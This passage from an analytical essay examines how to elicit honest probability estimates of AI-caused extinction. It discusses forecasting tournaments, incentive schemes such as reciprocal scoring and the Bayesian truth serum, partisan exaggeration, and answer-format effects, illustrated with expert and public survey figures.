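From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion, with rewards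 for persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-run questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. That record gives no reason to prefer either group's extinction forecasts. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, there would be little reason to trust it more on extinction, since someone can be good at predicting AI test scores or the price of renewable energy without being good at judging whether AI will kill everyone. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

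Choice-matching, one of the schemes in Lehmann's review, also ties some of the payment to the answer that can't be checked. A participant might say whether the chance of extinction is above or below 5%, then forecast the warning sign. Her payment would depend partly on the accuracy of her own forecast and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same side of 5%. If she thinks people who share her view of extinction will forecast the sign more accurately than those who don't, answering honestly puts her in their group and raises her expected payment.

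The scheme works only if participants see the two questions as closely related, and they may not. Ewa Zawojska and Michał Krawczyk tried it in Warsaw with questions about paying for solar panels and for planting trees. Only 54% of respondents thought support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. Partisanship is another problem. If Ruth thinks Democrats are better forecasters than Republicans, choice-matching gives her a financial reason to pick the answer she associates with Democrats, even if she doesn't believe it.

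### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring lets researchers pay forecasters without waiting to see whether the event happens. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and, once both have answered, paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to be careful and unbiased, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

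Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they had 1,284 people recruited online make ten forecasts for the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group knew that the five members closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. Another group could win the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

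| Group | Median error in central forecasts | Median error in full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower numbers are better. All are negative because a few very bad forecasts raised that average. On people's central forecasts, reciprocal scoring reduced errors nearly as much as rewarding the truth directly. On the full range, which included high and low estimates, it reduced them about two-thirds as much.

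Lehmann points out that this was an easier test than reciprocal scoring would normally face. Participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, a panel of proven experts, rather than those of another group like themselves, and may well have assumed that the experts would be close to the truth. The researchers also rewarded the superforecasters for matching the real outcomes. A panel forecasting extinction would have no such incentive to answer honestly.

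In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters predicted how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Each member earned more for being closer to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, even though they couldn't communicate.

But forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The median forecast for American deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They estimated that the difference was typically about 15%.

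Karger and colleagues recognise that people may shade their forecasts if they expect others to be biased. In their model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize should state a weighted average of her own estimate and the forecast she expects from others. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is 5% but expects the other group to say 20%, because its members want to draw attention to the danger. If she gives both goals equal weight, she should say 12.5%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should say about 16%. Reciprocal scoring pays her for predicting the other group's forecast, so a bigger prize moves her answer closer to that group's exaggeration.

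Paying respondents to match a panel of experts would also shrink the partisan gap by encouraging them to misreport their beliefs. Suppose Ruth sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 20%, Walt sincerely puts it at 2%, and both expect the panel to say 5%. The payment would move both their answers towards 5%. A researcher who took the smaller gap as a sign of earlier misreporting would be mistaken, because Ruth's and Walt's unpaid answers were sincere.

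Karger and colleagues recommend choosing forecasters with strong track records, which makes it less reasonable to expect bias. They also worry about laziness, since writing down zero deaths from future pandemics wins the prize if everyone expects everyone else to do the same. In their model, one forecaster who always does careful work can prevent this, as long as the others know such a person is taking part. But the 2022 tournament showed that careful people with good records disagree about extinction, so knowing that a colleague is careful wouldn't tell a forecaster what number to expect. The tournament paid bonuses for predicting other participants' long-run forecasts, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

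Related schemes have shown promising results on questions with known answers. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues of forecasts about unlikely events. Scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcomes did. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* (2026) scores each AI model's forecasts against a combination of the other models' forecasts. These scores correlated strongly with scores based on the outcomes. The correlation shows that the combined forecast is usually a good substitute for the truth on ordinary questions, but it can't show this for extinction, because all the models could share the same mistake about it.

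### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum tries to reward people for honesty without making them follow the majority. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes giving high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and then predicts what share of people will choose each answer. The score for someone who chooses answer k is

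ln(x_k / m_k) + α × Σ x_j × ln(y_j / x_j).

Here x is the actual share of people choosing an answer, y is the person's own prediction of that share, and m is the geometric mean of the group's predictions, found by multiplying all n predictions together and taking the nth root. The sum Σ is over all possible answers, and α is a positive number that sets how much prediction accuracy counts.

Suppose the question is whether there is at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction before 2100. Everyone predicts that 25% of respondents will say "yes", but 40% do. The first part of the score is ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 for saying "yes" and ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22 for saying "no". Everyone made the same wrong prediction, so the second part is −0.05 for everyone when α is 1. The totals are 0.42 for "yes" and −0.28 for "no".

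To see why this could encourage honesty, suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share of people who believe "yes" is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. Each person then treats her own belief as a clue. Someone who believes "yes" is more likely to live in a world with many believers, so by Bayes' rule she gives the 60% share a chance of three in four. Someone who believes "no" gives it one in three. Their best predictions of the "yes" share are 50% and 33% respectively. If everyone answers honestly, the first part of the score will be:

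| Answer | If 60% believe "yes" | If 20% believe "yes" | Expected by a "yes" believer | Expected by a "no" believer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to score higher by telling the truth, even someone who believes "no" and thinks there is a one in three chance that most people disagree with her. The scores do not depend on whether AI will cause extinction, so researchers can pay people as soon as the survey ends.

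Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start with the same view of how common each belief is and draw the same conclusions from holding the same belief. Democrats and Republicans who follow different news may do neither. Lehmann notes that respondents' starting views differ a lot in some published data.

Each person must also expect the others to be honest. In the example where 40% said "yes", suppose only 20% of people really believed it, and a quarter of the rest said "yes" to express their anger at AI companies. If nobody had predicted these extra answers, "yes" would still be more common than expected, and everyone who gave one would score 0.42. A group can also answer dishonestly without lowering its average score. When α is 1, the scores always average zero, so if everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, each person scores zero, the same as the average for an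 honest group.

The serum also needs a fixed set of answers, but the answer to a question about catastrophe may be any percentage. Lehmann discusses a similar difficulty with Bayesian markets, in which people bet on how many others will answer "yes". Researchers could ask whether the chance of a major AI crisis this century is at least 1%, then at least 2%, and so on up to 100%, but few participants would willingly finish such a survey.

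### Does the truth serum work on real people?

Early evidence on the truth serum was favourable. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which items they recognised from lists of brand names, scientific terms and the like. A third of the items did not exist. People whose pay depended on their truth-serum scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items. According to Lehmann, participants made more false claims when they earned a little money for every item they said they recognised, but the truth serum removed almost all of that increase. This is promising for partisan surveys, where the pleasure of cheering, rather than a small payment, tempts people to answer falsely.

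Most such studies tell participants that honest answers will earn the most, but don't explain the formula, which participants would struggle to follow. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that it tests whether people believe the researchers, not whether the scoring works. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants instead saw their scores after each question. They were not promised that honesty would pay, but they still became more accurate as the survey went on.

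The May 2025 version of Lehmann's review concludes that the intimidation method reliably makes answers more accurate. A study published two months later, *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025), casts doubt on that. Neville and Williams surveyed 877 people about ten statements that many would hesitate to endorse, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Some participants received a flat payment. Others read that researchers had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the higher-scoring half of them would earn a bonus. Some of this second group got their first bonus halfway through, to show that the researchers would keep their promise.

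Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to make people admit to more unpopular views, but it had the opposite effect. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 with the flat payment and about 23 with the truth serum, whether or not people could earn a bonus halfway through. Neville and Williams suggest that people may have tried harder to please the researchers once they knew that an algorithm would evaluate their answers. The researchers may also have misjudged which answers were embarrassing, in which case lower agreement could have been more honest. Philipp Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen had earlier tried to replicate a positive result and found no clear effect in either direction.

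People answering a question about AI catastrophe could react in the same way. If they think university researchers expect worried answers, being told that an algorithm can detect honesty might make them sound more worried. The instruction that honesty pays best is also not strictly true, because it holds only if the method's assumptions are met and the other participants are honest too. Lehmann warns that people who discover this may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

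A plain warning may work as well as the truth serum. Lehmann describes an experiment by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee in which students voted on whether to donate to a good cause. When the vote was hypothetical, 81% supported the donation, compared with 40% when they would really have to pay. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%. Telling students beforehand that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked equally well, and it needed no scoring formula and no promise that the researchers might be unable to keep.

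## What a correction would change in a stated probability

The treatments in the partisan studies narrowed gaps between groups by about a quarter on average. Suppose a warning against exaggeration did the same to the gap between people who fear extinction from AI and people who don't. That would not justify taking a quarter off any chance of extinction that a poll reports, because the studies measured the distance between two groups, and many different pairs of numbers are the same distance apart.

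### One smaller gap, four different averages

Imagine two camps of equal size. Members of the worried camp put the chance of extinction from AI at 40% on average, and members of the unworried camp put it at 4%. The gap is 36 points, so cutting it by a quarter leaves 27. The camps could get there in several ways:

| What changes | Worried camp | Unworried camp | Gap in points | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
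| Nothing | 40% | 4% | 36 | 22% |
| Both camps move equally far | 35.5% | 8.5% | 27 | 22% |
| Only the worried camp moves | 31% | 4% | 27 | 17.5% |
| Only the unworried camp moves | 40% | 13% | 27 | 26.5% |
| Everyone's answer falls by a quarter | 30% | 3% | 27 | 16.5% |

The last row shows the simple discount. If the camps had exaggerated equally in opposite directions, correcting their answers would leave the overall average at 22%. If only the unworried camp had understated the probability, the correction would raise the average.

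An experiment on AI could show which row was right by comparing each camp's answers with and without the warning. In the March 2025 inflation survey, for example, most of the change in the averages came from Democrats. Someone who borrows the figure of a quarter from studies of unemployment or immigration doesn't know how each camp's answers about AI would change.

The effect of a correction on the average also depends on the size of the camps. If only one person in ten belongs to the worried camp, the overall average starts at 7.6%. Removing exaggeration on both sides by moving each camp 4.5 points towards the other would then make the public look more worried. The average would rise to 11.2%, because nine people move up for every one who moves down.

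The effect of closing a quarter of the gap depends on how one measures the gap. Ezra Karger, who helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, discusses this in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *#200*. The difference between 3% and 0.3% is small in percentage points but tenfold as a ratio, and the ratio matters to anyone who multiplies the risk by the harm the disaster would do. The imaginary camps' estimates, 40% and 4%, also differ tenfold. Closing a quarter of that gap on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios, would give about 30% and 5.3%, with an average of 17.7%.

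This arithmetic doesn't show which camp was nearer the truth. Prior and colleagues' appeal reduced partisan bias without making people noticeably more accurate, and those researchers could check the answers against known facts, which nobody can do for forecasts of extinction. As Karger points out, the truth may lie outside the range of a set of forecasts, even though the set seems to imply that it lies within. The best estimate of the chance of extinction could be above 40% or below 4%.

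### Exaggerations that both camps share

People may also overstate the danger for reasons that have nothing to do with their camp, such as anger at AI companies. Let s be the number of points that everyone adds for a shared reason, and d the number of points by which each camp exaggerates in its own direction. For two camps of equal size,

gap = difference in beliefs + 2d

overall average = average belief + s.

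Exaggeration that both camps share does not change the gap between them. If everyone adds 10 points as a protest, the camps say 50% and 14% instead of 40% and 4%. The gap stays at 36 points, but the average rises from 22% to 32%. If a treatment persuaded everyone to stop adding those points, researchers who looked only at the gap would conclude that it had no effect.

The 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies misses shifts that move everyone's answers in the same direction, even when it scores answers by how well they suit the respondent's own party instead of measuring the gap between the parties. Such a shift makes one party's answers look more partisan and the other's less partisan, and the two changes roughly cancel.

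This cancellation suits the studies' original purpose because it limits the error when people in both parties look up the answers. But it would also hide a protest that people in both parties had joined.

A percentage scale also leaves more room to exaggerate a small risk than to play it down. Someone who believes the chance is 1% can understate it by only one percentage point but overstate it by 99. If 95 out of 100 such people answer honestly and the other five say 50% to make a point, the average rises to about 3.5% while the median stays at 1%.

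Using the median limits the effect of exaggerated answers only when few people exaggerate. In a US survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organization, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%.

### Taking a side without hiding a belief

Each person in the examples so far has had a belief that a correction might recover. But many people may never have thought about the chance of extinction from AI until a pollster asked.

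Suppose the question is whether that chance is above or below 5%, and people who distrust AI companies see "above" as their side's answer. Suppose also that their tastes for cheering are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where 1 is the value of honesty in Bullock and colleagues' model. The model then implies the following shares of people giving their side's answer, with and without an imaginary payment of 1 for being right:

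| Chance they give to their side's answer being right | Say "above" without payment | Say "above" with payment | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 45% | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

People in the bottom row, who have no idea which answer is right, cheer the most and don't respond to the payment at all.

The model fits this question less well than it fits one about unemployment. Nobody can look up whether "above 5%" is right, even after the century is over, because the world could survive whether the chance of catastrophe had been 1% or 20%. A respondent would have to think of the right answer as roughly the one a careful, well-informed judge would give.

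Suppose Ruth answers today and can choose any percentage. She has seen a few headlines, and anything from 1% to 30% sounds reasonable to her. She is angry with AI companies, so she says 30%. If she admired them, she might say 1%. Neither answer would contradict anything she believes, and she has no single real number that a researcher could substitute for her 30%.

The researcher can still learn from her answer that she has a low opinion of AI companies and doesn't think extinction is absurd. Offering "don't know" as an answer would help find people like her, as it did in the surveys on partisan facts. A poll could then report how many people have no estimate, instead of averaging their guesses with everyone else's.

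### Two percent or one in 30 million

Another way to find out whether people believe the number they give is to ask for it in two formats. Someone who firmly believes the chance is 2% should say "1 in 50" when a pollster asks for odds.

Most of the evidence on expressive responding comes from questions with a short list of answers. In the 2026 reanalysis, treatments clearly reduced partisan bias on questions with two to eight options. For sliders and open-ended answers, the formats in which people usually state probabilities, the estimated reductions were about as large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It is therefore unclear how much people cheer when they choose a number, though the inflation forecasts suggest that they sometimes do, or at least answer carelessly.

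The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared two answer formats, starting with a survey of 912 college graduates. Their median answers in percent were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. They then answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

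| Risk by 2100 | Median in percent | Median as 1 in X | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Cheering doesn't easily explain this drop in the median, because someone determined to condemn AI companies could have written "1 in 2" as readily as "50%". The drop suggests that few of these graduates were using a high number to make a point, though AI has become more political since.

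The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Reading about lightning and future presidents may have led people to think of extinction as similarly remote. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament's results suggested giving some people the same rare examples as percentages and others more common examples as odds.

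Each format also distorts answers in its own way. People tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then to overestimate their probability, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the tournament. Asking for a percentage may add to the overestimate by making people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may take odds of 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the bigger number. A respondent who made that mistake and wanted to sound alarmed would write a larger X in "1 in X", and so report a smaller chance. The paper recommends presenting a risk in more than one format. Pollsters could similarly show people that their 2% means 1 in 50 and ask whether they want to change it.

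Critics have suggested that AI researchers who answer "5%" in AI Impacts' surveys may really mean something tiny. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the percentages by arguing that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that, to its author's knowledge, researchers have observed the huge format effect only once, and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. The rounding argument is convincing for 5%, but less so for the graduates' 2% for AI, which is only one point above 1%.

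If both of the graduates' answers count equally, there is no neutral way to combine them. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%, while the geometric mean, which treats ratios evenly, is about 1 in 39,000. Correcting for a few points of cheering would change the result little compared with the choice of average.

Answers can still be stable when the question stays the same. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report on its regular panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 74% of people who forecast AI's effect on society a second time stayed within one point of their summer 2025 forecast. But people who give the same answer every year could still answer very differently if the question's format changed.

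### What experts expect

Experts have usually thought about AI longer than the public has, so they may have firmer beliefs to report. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the same panel answered questions about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

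| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who held both estimates for 2100 and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall chance at 6%. Another who accepted the same estimates but gave rapid progress a 90% chance would put it at 9.2%. An ordinary poll would record a disagreement about catastrophe, although the two experts differ only about the speed of progress.

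The panel estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, defined as AI causing an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If members of the public routinely inflated their answers to protest against AI, one might expect their median to be higher. They may still have inflated their answers, since their sincere estimates could have been lower than 35%.

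Other expert surveys give very different numbers, partly because they concern different things. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. That would be hard to reconcile with the other panel's 1% by 2030 if "catastrophic" meant the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

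In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for a third. The third version covered only disasters caused by humans losing control of AI, so its median should have been lower than that of the version covering any AI advance. Different researchers answered each version, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but the result is another sign that wording can change a median by several points.

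The median answer was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts uses this to show that people with a special interest in AI risk did not drive the result. It could also mean that 5% is a comfortable answer for anyone who thinks the danger is unlikely but worth mentioning.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 left experts and superforecasters far apart after four months of discussion. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. These were their median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe again means the deaths of more than 10% of humanity:

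| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The graduates' estimate of 2% for extinction from AI lies between those of the experts and the superforecasters, but their estimate of 1 in 30 million is far below both. A staff member at the institute thought the format would have less effect on experts, who had already formed considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, but the survey of graduates didn't test that.

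The tournament's two bonuses were for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts, and neither directly rewarded people for stating their real estimate of the chance of extinction.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. Across four tests of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But experts did worse on the cost of green hydrogen, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $3.50, while the superforecasters' was $4.50.

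Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This may show only that most participants gave low estimates, not that low estimates are more accurate. People who assume that others think as they do will predict the group well if their own views are typical of it.

Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. These believers also made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that people seek confirming evidence more freely when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. That would be congenial inference by a camp in the AI debate rather than by a political party. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only in several decades would produce the same pattern of forecasts.

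The experts were not a neutral sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Other participants blamed the written format and the time it took to follow other people's notes.

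In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither moved substantially towards the other.

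Applying the partisan average to this dispute would produce odd results. Closing a quarter of the gap by moving both sides equally would lower the worried group's estimate only slightly, from 20% to 17.5%, but would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.12% to 2.6%, more than 20 times its original value. Nothing in the study suggests that the skeptics had understated their beliefs.

The two sides agreed more closely about harm from AI over the next thousand years. People who were only supporting their camp would have had as much reason to disagree about the longer period, so part of the dispute is probably about how soon AI could become that dangerous.
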